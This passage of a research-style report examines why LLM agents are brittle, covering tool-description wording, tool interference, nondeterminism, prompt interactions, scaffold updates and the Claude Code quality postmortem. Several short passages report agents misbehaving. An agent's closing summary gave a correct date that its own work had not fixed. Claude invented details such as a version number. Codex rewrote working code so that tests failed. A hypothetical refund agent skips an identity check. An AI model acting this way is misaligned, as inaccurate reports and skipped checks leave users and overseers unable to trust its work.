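| Purpose and guidelines | 67.5% | 20.0% | 18.2% | 15.8% | 12.7% |
| Purpose and limitations | 47.5% | 24.5% | 18.2% | 21.1% | 16.4% |
| Purpose and examples | 62.5% | 17.8% | 18.2% | 26.3% | 10.9% |
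| Purpose and parameters | 40.0% | 20.0% | 6.1% | 15.8% | 18.2% |

No version of the tool descriptions worked best in every case. GPT-4.1 did better on finance tasks when the descriptions gave only the purpose and guidelines than when they were complete, but it did best on navigation tasks with the full text. A description that works well for one kind of task may therefore not suit another, even with the same model.

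In the finance case, the guidelines for the share-price tool included a practical instruction to set the end date one day late, because the tool leaves out the final day. The limitations section contained a vague remark about an unresolved contradiction in the documentation. Hasan and colleagues suggest that such remarks made the model less certain and diluted the useful advice. This is plausible, but they did not test it by removing only the remark.

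Leaving out the examples made no statistically significant difference in any of the five combinations. Each combination had between 19 and 55 tasks, so the test could have missed a moderate effect. For instance, GLM-4.5 solved ten web-search tasks with the examples and seven without them.

Here too, results for individual tasks changed more than the totals. Across the five combinations, agents solved 57 of 192 tasks with the full descriptions and 61 with the best shortened versions. They solved 11 tasks only with the full descriptions and 15 only with the shortened ones. Some of these differences are probably random. Even so, if a shop switched to the shorter text for its slightly higher score, its agent might stop completing tasks that customers depend on.

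Wang and colleagues found a clearer ranking in an experiment that measured which tool the model chose. For ten types of server, they generated descriptions that were good or poor in one respect and kept the code the same. They replaced the tools' names with random identifiers so that only the descriptions could guide the choice, then sent GPT-4o mini 100 requests for each server type. The requests ranged from "Read file." to detailed instructions with a full file path.

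| Quality of the description | Chosen when good | Chosen when poor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear function and conditions for use | 17.8% | 6.2% | 11.6 points |
| Accuracy | 15.9% | 7.1% | 8.8 points |
| Completeness | 14.3% | 8.4% | 5.9 points |
| Conciseness | 10.6% | 9.1% | 1.5 points |

The effects depended on how detailed users' requests were. A clear statement of function made a difference of 14.2 points for the shortest requests and 9.5 for the most detailed, while the effect of completeness rose from 3.6 to 8.3 points. A test suite of detailed requests could therefore underestimate the harm from a vague tool description, since real users often write less.

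The two studies are compatible because one measures whether a model chooses a tool and the other measures whether it uses the tool successfully. A clear statement of purpose helps a model find the tool, but completing the task also depends on the arguments the agent supplies, how it handles the results and how many steps it has left. Hasan and colleagues kept the statement of purpose in every version they tested, so their ablation cannot show how much it contributes.

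MCP makes it harder to act on these findings, because a server sends the same text to every model that connects. Hasan and colleagues built a component that replaces a server's descriptions with the operator's own before the model reads them. The operator can then adapt the text and is protected from unannounced rewording. However, if the tool itself changes and the operator doesn't notice, the saved description will become inaccurate.

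### Interference between tools

In the experiment by Faghih and colleagues, a competing tool's description was enough to take away most of the original tool's use, although the original's own description had not changed. Microsoft uses the term "tool-space interference" for cases where tools that are reasonable on their own make an agent less effective when present together. *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (2025) uses "distraction" for a narrower effect, in which adding other tools to the pool changes which tool the agent chooses.

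Microsoft's example is Magentic-One, a system of several cooperating agents that can reach GitHub through a web browser or the command line. Connecting GitHub's MCP server adds a third route. The system then has to choose a route at each step, and the routes don't share state. If one agent switches to another branch in the browser, the command line stays on the old branch. An agent that uses both could edit the wrong version of a file even though every tool worked as designed.

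Tool names often overlap. Microsoft found 775 tools that shared a name with another tool, and 32 servers had one called "search". Most servers offered four tools or fewer, but the largest had 256, and an operator may connect several servers at once. OpenAI's guidance, which Microsoft cites, recommends fewer than 20 tools at a time.

Some scaffolds avoid long tool lists by searching a library and showing the model only the closest matches. Tools can then interfere with one another during the search, before the model chooses one. *Beyond Static Tools* (2026) describes how a growing library fills with near-duplicates, such as two thermodynamic calculators with slightly different assumptions, which can push the right tool out of the search results. Even if the search returns the right tool, the model still has to tell it apart from the others.

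Testing each tool separately misses these effects because the competing text is absent. A formula makes the problem clearer. Let F be the agent's success rate with a given set of tools or descriptions. The interaction between two changes, a and b, is:

I(a, b) = F(both) − F(a only) − F(b only) + F(neither)

If the changes don't affect each other, the result is zero. *Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization* (2026) uses a similar measure, with the likelihood of a fixed output instead of the success rate, and notes that each pair requires four evaluations.

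Suppose the refund agent checks identities in 98% of runs. The shop considers adding a tool called find_customer, with the description "looks up a customer and confirms their details". On its own, this lowers the rate to 97%. Shortening the description of verify_identity to "checks a customer's details" leaves the rate at 98%. Separate tests would approve both changes. When the shop makes both, however, the two descriptions become hard to tell apart, the agent often calls find_customer instead of verify_identity, and the rate falls to 80%. If the two effects simply added together, the rate would be 97%, so the interaction is −17 percentage points.

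Checking every combination of tools quickly becomes impractical. Twenty tools form 190 pairs, and an interaction between two tools may depend on which others are present. An operator can more realistically test each change with the full set of tools the agent will have, and repeat the test when any supplier updates a server. This would catch the fall to 80%, but the operator would still have to work out which combination of changes caused it.

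The operator can also reduce the number of tools the model has to choose from. *ToolChoiceConfusion* (2026) proposes a filter that records what each tool requires and produces, and uses this to select which tools the model can see at each step. In the shop, such a filter could hide process_refund until verify_identity had succeeded. The agent then could not call process_refund too early, however its description was worded. But the filter would have to cover every tool that can issue a refund, including any that the payment company adds later.

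## Why does a small difference spread through a whole run?

A reworded line may change a dozen tokens in a request of many thousands, yet the agent can finish the run having done something quite different. The reason lies in how a language model writes. It produces one token at a time and calculates the probabilities for each from all the text before it. For a context c and a response of n tokens, x₁ to xₙ:

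P(x₁, …, xₙ | c) = P(x₁ | c) × P(x₂ | c, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | c, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

An edit to the system prompt changes c, which appears in every factor. Once one token differs, it also affects the probabilities of all later tokens.

Tool calls then widen the difference, because the agent's later steps depend on the information they return. Suppose the shop's refund agent also has a tool that looks up orders. In one run the agent writes "first I'll find the customer" and calls verify_identity. In another it writes "first I'll find the order" and calls the lookup tool, which returns the order along with the customer's name and address. With those details in its context, the agent may treat the customer as already identified and call process_refund without calling verify_identity.

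The early steps in this chain follow from how the models work, and researchers have observed them in recorded runs. The evidence is more mixed on whether the final result also changes.

### From a reworded prompt to a different token

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, analysed how a rewording changes the probability of the next token. Each layer of a model turns the prompt into a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. Let h₀ and h₁ be the hidden states of two prompts with the same meaning, and π(y | h) the probability of a next token y. A first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a curved function by a straight line near one point, gives:

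log π(y | h₁) − log π(y | h₀) ≈ g · (h₁ − h₀)

Here g is the gradient, which measures how strongly the log-probability responds to a small change in each number. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the right-hand side cannot be larger than the product of the two lengths, so to the same approximation:

|log π(y | h₁) − log π(y | h₀)| ≤ ‖g‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖

Liu and Chu found that the 11 small models they tested tend to move the hidden states for two wordings of a prompt further apart. In Llama 3.2-3B, the distance grew from almost zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. If the two states had stayed nearly the same, the choice of wording could hardly have mattered. The gradient shrank across the layers, but not enough to keep the bound on the wording's effect low.

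A high upper bound doesn't prove that the actual difference is large, because the hidden states could differ in a direction that has no effect on the next token. Liu and Chu therefore copied one prompt's hidden state over the other's at a chosen layer and let the model continue from there. For Qwen1.5-4B, the average gap in log-probability fell from 2.49 to 1.66 when they did this a quarter of the way through the layers, and to 0.73 three-quarters of the way through. A gap of 2.49 means that one wording makes the correct answer about 12 times as likely as the other does, and a gap of 0.73 means about twice as likely. This supports their account, but larger reductions at deeper layers are partly to be expected, since copying the state at the last layer would remove the gap completely.

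The analysis helps explain why two prompts with the same meaning can lead to different next tokens, but it explains much less about agents. The largest model had 4 billion parameters, and most tests measured one token, the letter of a multiple-choice answer. Liu and Chu leave generation over several steps to future work. The formula doesn't include tool results, so it cannot predict which rewording would make the refund agent skip a check. A straight-line approximation is also doubtful over distances as large as those Liu and Chu measured.

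### Why runs differ at temperature zero

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in 2025, explains why the same prompt can produce different responses at temperature zero. It starts from the fact that computers store numbers with limited precision. If a computer kept only three digits, 1230 + 23.4 would come out as 1250 instead of 1253.4. Because of this rounding, the order of operations can change the result. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ equals 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) equals 0.1.

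The order varies because a server processes several customers' requests together, and the software splits up its sums differently depending on how many requests are in the batch. The refund agent's reply can therefore depend on how busy the provider's server is. Many engineers assumed that the order varies because parallel processors finish at unpredictable times. Thinking Machines rejects this explanation for language models, because the same calculation on the same batch gives identical results every time.

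The rounding differences are tiny, so presumably they change the chosen token only when two candidates are almost tied. To see how often this happens, Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero. The first 102 tokens were the same in every response. The responses split at the next token, where 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After 1,000 tokens there were 80 different responses, and the most common one appeared only 78 times.

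The company also wrote software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 responses generated with it were identical. In a separate speed test, the software slowed a job from 26 seconds to 42. An operator can install such software only if it runs the model on its own servers.

Even if a model always gave the same response to the same prompt, a slightly different prompt could produce a different response. A shop that tested one customer message would get the same result every time, but that result might not hold for a customer who sent the message without a comma.

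### How early runs diverge, and how often the outcome changes

Bjarnason and colleagues made the largest measurement of this variation in agents. They combined three models (Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview and Devstral-2) with two scaffolds and two temperature settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, producing 60,000 trajectories. Within each combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

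Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the spread in any combination. It also lowered DeepSWE-preview's average score on one scaffold from 31.4% to 20.4%.

The researchers then compared pairs of runs token by token. At each model's usual temperature, the median point of divergence was the fifth token after the shared prompt for DeepSWE-preview and the ninth for Qwen3-32B. At temperature zero, the medians were the 56th and 32nd tokens. In all these cases, the runs diverged within the first 1% of the trajectory.

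In one example, the task was to change Django, a framework for building websites, so that programmers could loop directly over a Paginator, an object that divides a list into pages. Two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning. At token 94, the first continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the second with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run then searched a single file, and the second searched the whole directory. Both found the right code, but the first run inserted the new method in the wrong place and broke the file, while the second solved the task.

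Bjarnason and colleagues attribute the opposite outcomes to the split at token 94. The recorded runs show different words, searches and results, but the causal claim is an inference, because the first run had found the correct file and made its fatal mistake later, after many other chances to diverge. The researchers could test the claim by restarting the agent many times from each version of token 94 and comparing the success rates.

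Most diverging runs still end with the same result. With one scaffold, Devstral-2 solved 49.1% of tasks in all five attempts and 76.2% in at least one, which means it failed 23.8% in all five. The five attempts agreed on 72.9% of tasks. For DeepSWE-preview with the other scaffold, they agreed on 62.6%. Runs in these experiments almost always differ in wording early on, but this changes the result only on some tasks, probably those near the limit of what the model can do.

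Differences can also fade. In *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, Kaplanski (2026) fed GPT-4o mini's output back to it for 30 steps and grouped the resulting texts by similarity. Two undisturbed runs from the same prompt ended in different groups about 35% of the time. Kaplanski also inserted 400 tokens of new text partway through some runs. When the loop kept only the latest 12,000 characters, about 36% of these runs left their original group and were still outside it at the end. When the loop kept its full history, about half did.

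How long a difference lasts may therefore depend on how much history the scaffold keeps. But Kaplanski's loops had no tools, and the effects of a tool call can outlast the text in the context. If an agent issues a refund, condensing its memory of the refund doesn't reverse the payment.

### Do longer runs vary more?

Bjarnason and colleagues expect variation to grow with the length of a run, but they did not measure this. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence. It tested agents on 106 office tasks in 23 real business applications, such as accounting and customer-management software. Most tasks took more than 100 steps, and each had weighted checkpoints that gave partial credit for unfinished work.

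Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted a staff grievance case three times from an identical starting state and earned 0%, 21% and 68% of the available points. On an expense claim, Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 80%, 70% and 10%, while Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro scored 10% all three times. Shi and colleagues report that scores varied most on complex tasks across several applications and least on simple tasks in one. They attribute this to longer workflows having more points at which a run can take a bad route, after which the agent may not have enough steps left to recover.

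The evidence for the claim about variation comes from individual cases. In a related result, average scores across the whole benchmark fall as tasks get longer, from about 53% on the simplest tasks to under 20% on those with the longest trajectories. Longer tasks also tended to involve more applications and checkpoints, so length alone may not explain the drop. Long workflows plausibly vary more, but the evidence so far is suggestive.

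### The compounding model and its limits

A simple model shows why small changes could matter so much in long runs. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and one wrong step ruins the run, the chance of completing n steps is:

P(success) = pⁿ

An agent that is 99% reliable at each step completes a 50-step run 61% of the time, compared with 36% if it is 98% reliable. An edit that lowers per-step reliability by one percentage point would be hard to notice in a test of single steps, yet it would turn nearly a quarter of 50-step runs from successes into failures.

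Shi and colleagues use the same formula to explain why agents passed many checkpoints but rarely finished a task. An agent with a 95% chance of passing each of twelve independent checkpoints would pass all twelve 54% of the time.

Real agents can correct their mistakes. If e is the chance of an error at each step and r is the share of errors that the agent repairs, the formula becomes:

P(success) = (1 − e(1 − r))ⁿ

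An agent that makes errors on 2% of its steps and repairs 80% of them succeeds in 82% of 50-step runs. If it repairs only half, it succeeds in 61%. A prompt edit can therefore lower the success rate without causing any new errors. For example, an instruction to "resolve each request in as few steps as possible" might stop the agent from checking its work.

An agent can also notice an error and fail to repair it. In the expense task, Claude Opus 4.6 entered a bill with the wrong date, noticed the mistake at step 124 and tried to fix it, but never checked whether the correction had worked. The date was still wrong at the end of the run, although the agent's closing summary gave the correct one.

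Later steps also depend on earlier ones. In another task, the same model had to create a customer record for a company, Arcturus Digital, but it created one for the contact person, Elena Vasquez, and attached the invoices and payment to her record. When it later looked up the balance, the report showed "Elena Vasquez (Arcturus Digital)" with the expected amount, and the model took this as confirmation. The record itself was worth one point out of 33, but the model lost ten points because of the mistake.

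When one mistake causes several failures, the failures cluster, so ten failures can spoil one run instead of ten. For a given average pass rate, clustering therefore leaves more runs free of errors than pⁿ predicts. Claude Opus 4.7 earned 43.9% of the points on the benchmark. At that rate, ten independent checkpoints would all pass about 0.03% of the time, but the model completed 3.8% of the tasks. Differences in task difficulty explain part of the gap.

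*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) found the same pattern for constraints on a single answer. Models that met each of eight constraints about 41% of the time met all eight in 5.7% of cases. If meeting one constraint were independent of meeting the others, the rate would be 0.08%. An operator who multiplied step reliabilities together could therefore badly misjudge how often an agent completes a task.

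### Why the effect of one instruction depends on the others

The model reads the operator's instructions together, so the effect of one line can depend on the rest. A prompt with 100 instructions contains 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs that could interact. Paixão and colleagues captured requests from five coding agents and found that they contained about 185 sentence-length segments on average, not counting tool definitions. If each segment were an instruction, there would be about 17,000 pairs.

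Most pairs have nothing to do with each other. Mason (2026), in *Arbiter*, divided Claude Code's system prompt from February 2026 into 56 blocks and used filters to select the pairs of blocks that could conflict, which left between 100 and 200 comparisons. They revealed 21 problems:

- Four were direct contradictions. A general section told the model to "ALWAYS" use a to-do-list tool, TodoWrite, while the instructions for saving and submitting code told it to "NEVER" use it.
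- Thirteen were rules that appeared in two or three places with slightly different wording, such as the requirement to read a file before editing it.
- Two left it unclear which instruction had priority.
- Two were unstated dependencies between sections.

Mason also used language models to review the prompts of two other coding agents. The review showed that Gemini CLI's prompt required a sentence of explanation before every tool call but limited output to fewer than three lines, so an agent that makes several calls can't follow both instructions.

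Mason examined the text of the prompts but did not test how the agents behaved. The contradictions may do little harm, since a model could sensibly treat the narrow ban on TodoWrite as an exception to the general rule. But the outcome may then depend on how strongly each line is worded. Someone who made the general rule more emphatic might change how the agent submits code without having looked at the instructions for submitting it.

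The effect of one instruction can depend almost entirely on another. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) tested Claude Code and Codex on 40 projects in which the instruction file, AGENTS.md, no longer matched the code. Without further guidance, the agents followed the existing code in about 4% of their choices. Adding one sentence elsewhere, with AGENTS.md unchanged, raised this to 91.4%. In 20 of 80 runs without the sentence, Codex rewrote working code to match the outdated file, and in 17 of those the project's original tests then failed. With the sentence, Codex never rewrote working code to match the file.

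That sentence was meant to change how the agents treated the file, but even unrelated instructions can weaken each other. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), two older models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5, obeyed a limit on characters per line 99% and 97% of the time when it was the only instruction, but 20% and 2% of the time when there were five others. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) found a milder decline in newer models. As the number of instructions rose from one to twenty, the share followed fell from about 96% to 60% for a Claude Sonnet model, 43% for a Gemini model and 20% for GPT-5 mini. The output contains no warning that the model has dropped an instruction. If the refund shop kept adding rules about tone and length, identity checks could become less frequent even though none of the new rules mentioned them.

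An instruction can also appear useless because another one does the same job. *PROMPT* (2026) tested parts of a prompt separately and together on a simple visual task, in which a model had to report which way a letter E was pointing. One part prohibited certain kinds of reasoning. It changed accuracy by at most 2.3 percentage points when the prompt also contained a rule for decoding the letter's direction. Removing it from another version of the prompt hurt performance in one test and improved it in another. *PROMPT* concludes that the effect of the prohibition depended partly on whether the rule was present.

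This makes it risky to clean up a prompt one line at a time. If the refund shop states the identity rule both in its system prompt and in the description of process_refund, deleting either copy might change nothing, but deleting both would leave the agent with no instruction to check identities.

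## What happens when the scaffold is updated and the model stays the same?

Vendors update their coding agents frequently. Paixão and colleagues counted 494 stable releases of Claude Code between February 2025 and August 2026, or nearly one a day. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that most coding agents either update themselves or press the user to update. An agent built on a vendor's scaffold can therefore start behaving differently even though its operator has edited nothing and the model is the same. People tend to blame the model when this happens, but in the best-documented case they were largely wrong.

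### Three changes to Claude Code

In March and April 2026, many users of Claude Code complained that Claude had become worse at programming. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) describes them swapping anecdotes and benchmarks online to work out what had changed, and Fortune (2026) reported that several had cancelled their subscriptions. On April 23, Anthropic published a postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traced the complaints to three changes in the scaffold. The API, which other developers use to reach the models, had not changed.

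| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 | April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning | March 26 | April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Length limits added to the system prompt | April 16 | April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Lowering the effort was a deliberate trade-off. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results but was much faster on most tasks. The company announced the change inside the product and later made the setting easier to find, but most users stayed on the default. It restored high effort after users said they would rather have better results by default and choose a lower setting for simple jobs. Anthropic had misjudged what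 its users wanted, but the setting performed roughly as it had in testing, so this wasn't brittleness.

The second change introduced an ordinary programming error. Claude Code normally resends the model's earlier reasoning with each request so the model can see why it made its previous edits. Anthropic's servers keep a temporary copy of recent requests, which makes the next one cheaper to process, but discard it after a period of inactivity. To save users some of the cost of resuming sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, engineers decided to delete the old reasoning once. Because of the error, the scaffold kept deleting reasoning at every later turn. If the user sent a message while the agent was using a tool, the scaffold deleted even the reasoning from the current turn.

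The agent kept working with less and less record of the reasons for its actions. Users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. The repeated deletions also stopped new requests from matching the stored copies, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than they expected.

Human reviewers, automated code review, unit tests, end-to-end tests and the staff's own daily use all missed the bug. It appeared only in sessions that were resumed after sitting idle. An unrelated change in how the program displayed reasoning also suppressed it in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested the public version. The engineers needed more than a week to find the cause. Afterwards they gave the faulty code and the code it depended on to Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and only Opus 4.7 found the bug.

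### How the length limit passed weeks of tests

The third change most resembled the small prompt edits that operators make every day. Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released on April 16, wrote more than its predecessor. To shorten its output, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic had tested the line internally for several weeks without seeing a regression in any of its evaluations.

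While investigating the complaints, engineers ran line-by-line ablations of the prompt on a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the length limits at once.

InfoQ (2026) attributes the miss to an evaluation suite that was too narrow to detect a 3% drop. That could mean that the original tasks did not depend on the text between tool calls, or that there were too few runs to separate a small drop from noise. The postmortem doesn't specify which. It does mention that the extra text made Opus 4.7 better at hard problems, which suggests that the limit may have done harm by reducing the notes that the agent could draw on later. A suite of mostly easier tasks would hardly detect that loss.

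According to the postmortem, the line caused the problem "in combination with other prompt changes", so an early test of the line alone could have been sound and still failed to predict how the released version would behave.

Anthropic does not give the number of runs behind the 3% figure, or say whether it means percentage points or a proportion of the original score. Engineers who remove many lines and check each removal on many evaluations will see some drops by chance. But the same drop appeared in two models, which makes coincidence less likely, and removing a line about length was an easy precaution.

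### Why three causes looked like one decline

The changes reached different users at different times. From March 4, the lower effort setting affected everyone who kept the default. From March 26, the bug affected only people who resumed idle sessions, some of whom were also on the lower setting until April 7. The length limits arrived six days after the bug fix. Users would have described different symptoms with different starting dates. Anthropic says the combined effect looked like "broad, inconsistent degradation".

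Averages were little help in detecting the problems. If a bug affects a tenth of all sessions and lowers their success rate by 20 percentage points, the overall rate falls by only two points, which is easy to miss even though the affected users have a much worse agent. Anthropic began looking into reports in early March but at first could not tell them apart from the normal variation in user feedback. Neither its staff's use of the product nor its evaluations reproduced the problems. An engineering executive quoted by LeadDev noted that about seven weeks passed between the first change and the postmortem.

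Anthropic then changed how it releases updates:

- More of its staff will use exactly the version that the public gets, where many had been using a build for testing new features.
- Every change to Claude Code's system prompt will go through a broad set of evaluations on each model, and engineers will keep running ablations line by line.
- Instructions written for one model will apply only to that model. The length limits were a response to Opus 4.7's wordiness, but the older models received them too.
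- Any change that might make the agent less capable will get a waiting period, more evaluations and a gradual release.

The gradual release could have helped with the first change, which looking harder for bugs would not have stopped. If Anthropic had given only some users medium effort in March, it could have compared their reactions with everyone else's before changing the default.

Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, says that Claude Code's system prompt has since shrunk by 80% and that lists of prohibitions can make the newest models' results worse.

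### A user's session logs

One of the most widely shared complaints from outside Anthropic was *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, which the GitHub user benvanik (2026) posted with an analysis of 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* identifies the complaint's author as Stella Laurenzo of the chip maker AMD, who wrote that her team had mined months of logs.

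| Period in 2026 | Files read per edit | Edits to files not recently read | User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 30 to February 12 | 6.6 | 6.2% | 0.9 |
| February 13 to March 7 | 2.8 | 24.2% | 1.9 |
| March 8 to March 23 | 2.0 | 33.7% | 5.9 |

The agent had switched from studying the code before changing it to editing first. This finding comes from counts of recorded actions, which are better evidence than general impressions. A test that checked only whether the final code worked could have missed the change.

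However, the dates do not fit Anthropic's account. Weekly reads per edit fell from 5.2 to 2.8 in mid-February, more than two weeks before the first of the three changes. In a reply to the complaint, Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team pointed to another change. When Opus 4.6 launched in February, Claude Code began letting the model choose how long to reason at each step, an option called adaptive thinking. The new model and the new default both arrived shortly before the drop, so the logs cannot be used to separate their effects.

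The analysis blames shallower reasoning, but the two sides disagree about what the logs contain. From early March, Claude Code increasingly stored sessions without the text of the model's reasoning. Cherny said this change hid the reasoning without reducing it, and had probably distorted the results. To work around the missing text, the analysis estimates the amount of reasoning from the length of a signature attached to each block, which had a correlation of 0.97 with the length of the text where both were available. By that estimate, reasoning had fallen by about 67% in late February, before the text began to disappear. Cherny did not dispute that fall, and said that adaptive thinking and the lower effort setting would have contributed to it.

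Other limits are more serious:

- The logs come from a single user's work on four projects, and Claude wrote the analysis.
- The baseline is only two weeks long, because Claude had deleted most of the January logs. Within it, the weekly ratio dropped from 21.8 to 6.3 to 5.2, so the "good" period was already unstable.
- The workload changed. The user went from one to three sessions at a time in February to ten or more in March, and requests to the model rose from 1,498 to 119,341. The analysis attributes part of the increase to wasted effort, but new projects may simply have called for a different mix of reading and editing.
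- A script for catching phrases such as "good stopping point" fired 173 times after March 8 and never before. But the user built it in response to those very incidents, so the earlier zero means little.

The logs show that behaviour very likely changed for this user, but not why. The postmortem's list of three changes may also be incomplete. In another exchange, bcherny read five transcripts from a user whose sessions had all run at high effort. Claude had invented details, such as a version number, at exactly the steps where it had produced no reasoning. He suspected the cause was adaptive thinking, which is not on the list.

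### Thirty-five releases with one model

To isolate the effect of scaffold updates, Ben Sghaier and colleagues connected 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, an open-source coding agent from Alibaba, to the same copy of Qwen3-Next-80B. They hosted the model themselves so that no provider could change it. Each release attempted the same 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified twice, with a limit of ten minutes per task, for a total of 3,500 runs.

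The agent solved 30.5% of tasks on average, with no significant trend across releases (Spearman correlation 0.208, p = 0.231). Scores ranged from 23% to 39%, and one of the earliest versions scored highest.

Token use per task rose 71%, from about 391,000 in the first nine releases to about 668,000 in the latest ones. The paper's abstract describes this as nearly double. Part of the increase came from the first request, which grew by about 8%, and from runs taking 18% more turns. Because the scaffold resends the whole conversation at each turn, total token use grows faster than the number of turns. Even so, if the text added per turn had stayed the same length, these two changes would have raised the total by only 27% to 39%. Longer tool results, or a few very long runs, probably account for the rest.

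Single releases could change costs abruptly. Version 0.1.5 came out a day after 0.1.4 and solved the same 26% of tasks, but it used 52% more tokens. Its developers had rewritten the search tools and changed how the agent presents tool results to the model. From version 0.2.3 to 0.3.0, token use rose by 131% while the share of solved tasks went from 26% to 33%. (A later passage of the paper puts these two increases at 139% and 182%, but the smaller figures match its token counts.)

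Every regression that Ben Sghaier and colleagues document had passed Qwen Code's automated checks. The project has more than 300 unit, integration and end-to-end tests, but none of them runs the agent on representative coding tasks or sets a limit on tokens. The tests check that the search tool returns correct results, but they can't detect that the model now needs three more searches to find the same file.

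### How firm is the flat result?

With only 50 tasks, the standard error of one run is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50), or about 7 percentage points, when the success rate is near 50%, and 6.5 points at this agent's average of 30.5%. The second run reduces the error less than 50 new tasks would, because it repeats the same ones.

Comparisons between releases are more precise than this suggests, because every release faced the same tasks and only run-to-run variation adds noise. The two runs of a task disagreed in 12.3% of cases, which implies a standard error of about 2.5 points for one release's average score and 3.5 points for the difference between two releases. The paper highlights a jump from 27% to 34% after a release that included a five-line change to the default sampling settings. That difference is two standard errors, which is borderline for a single comparison, and a jump of that size could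 have arisen by chance in any of the 34 pairs of neighbouring releases.

The close agreement between runs limits how much of the change in scores from release to release can be due to randomness. Ben Sghaier and colleagues argue that it rules randomness out as the source, but it doesn't. If all 35 releases were equally good, chance would typically spread their scores over about 10 points. The actual spread was 16 points, so some releases probably were better than others.

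The evidence on the overall trend is weaker. A 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from roughly −0.14 to 0.51, which is compatible with a slight decline or a moderate improvement. The benchmark measures only bug fixing, and much of the work in these releases went into things that nobody would expect to raise the score, such as new output formats and translated menus. Later releases may also have been better suited to newer models than to the one in the experiment. The evidence that cost rose is much stronger, with a correlation of 0.743 and a p-value below 0.0001.

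The researchers also single out two parts of the scaffold where changes do the most damage. One is the provider layer, which formats requests for the model and interprets its responses. Releases that mostly added code there tended to solve fewer tasks than the release before. The other is context management, which determines what the model sees of the conversation so far. Additions there were associated with higher token use.

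These two parts plausibly matter, because they control everything that passes between the scaffold and the model, but the statistical evidence is weak. The study had ten components, nine measures of change and three measures of quality, which allows up to 270 correlations in each of its two analyses. At the usual threshold, about 13 of 270 would look significant by chance, and the tables list only five significant correlations in one analysis and six in the other. The paper describes its p-values as corrected for multiple testing, but they match the uncorrected values. The main example of a harmful provider change, version 0.5.0, is also doubtful, because the paper gives that version's success rate as 32.5% in one place and 27% in another.

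### How large can scaffold effects be?

Qwen Code's releases mostly made gradual changes. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how much a single part of a scaffold can matter in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*. They built a scaffold with interchangeable parts and varied one part at a time. In one comparison, the agent had either a full set of tools for reading, searching and editing files, or little more than a shell, which runs typed commands. The table gives success rates on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work.

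| Model | SWE-bench, full tools | SWE-bench, shell only | Terminal-Bench, full tools | Terminal-Bench, shell only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% | 10.2% | 13.5% | 3.4% |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% | 42.4% | 28.1% | 23.6% |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% | 69.4% | 44.9% | 50.6% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 68.6% | 45.4% | 37.1% | 43.8% |

Mistral's model scored slightly higher than the largest Nemotron on SWE-bench when both had the full tools, but 24 points lower when both had only a shell. Nearly a third of its shell-only SWE-bench runs ended before it had edited any file, compared with about 1% of runs with the full tools. The largest Nemotron did better with only a shell, and at less than half the cost per task, apparently because it combined several operations in each command.

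Removing the tools also removed some safeguards, including a rule that the agent must read a file before editing it and an automatic check for errors after each edit. The comparison therefore measures the effect of the whole interface, and the change is much bigger than those in most updates. But it shows that a scaffold change can help one model and badly hurt another, and that it can help the same model on one kind of task and hurt it on another. A vendor that tests an update only on its newest model learns little about how the update will affect customers who still use an older one.

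The effect of a scaffold change can also depend on how close a task comes to the scaffold's limits. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compared two configurations of one scaffold on 169 tasks, using the model Qwen3.6-35B. The first kept the full conversation and stopped when it no longer fitted. The second shortened old tool results as space ran out and stepped in when the agent repeated itself. With room for about 20,000 tokens, the first solved 43 tasks and the second solved 72. With room for about 262,000, they solved 102 and 101.

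An operator who tested only with ample room would have concluded that the two configurations were equivalent. The bug in Claude Code was hard to find for a similar reason, because it had no effect until a session had been idle for an hour. Even with ample room, the two configurations had different outcomes on 19 of the 169 tasks, with ten solved only by the first and nine only by the second. Lewis ran each task once per configuration, so we can't tell which of these differences came from the scaffold and which from chance.

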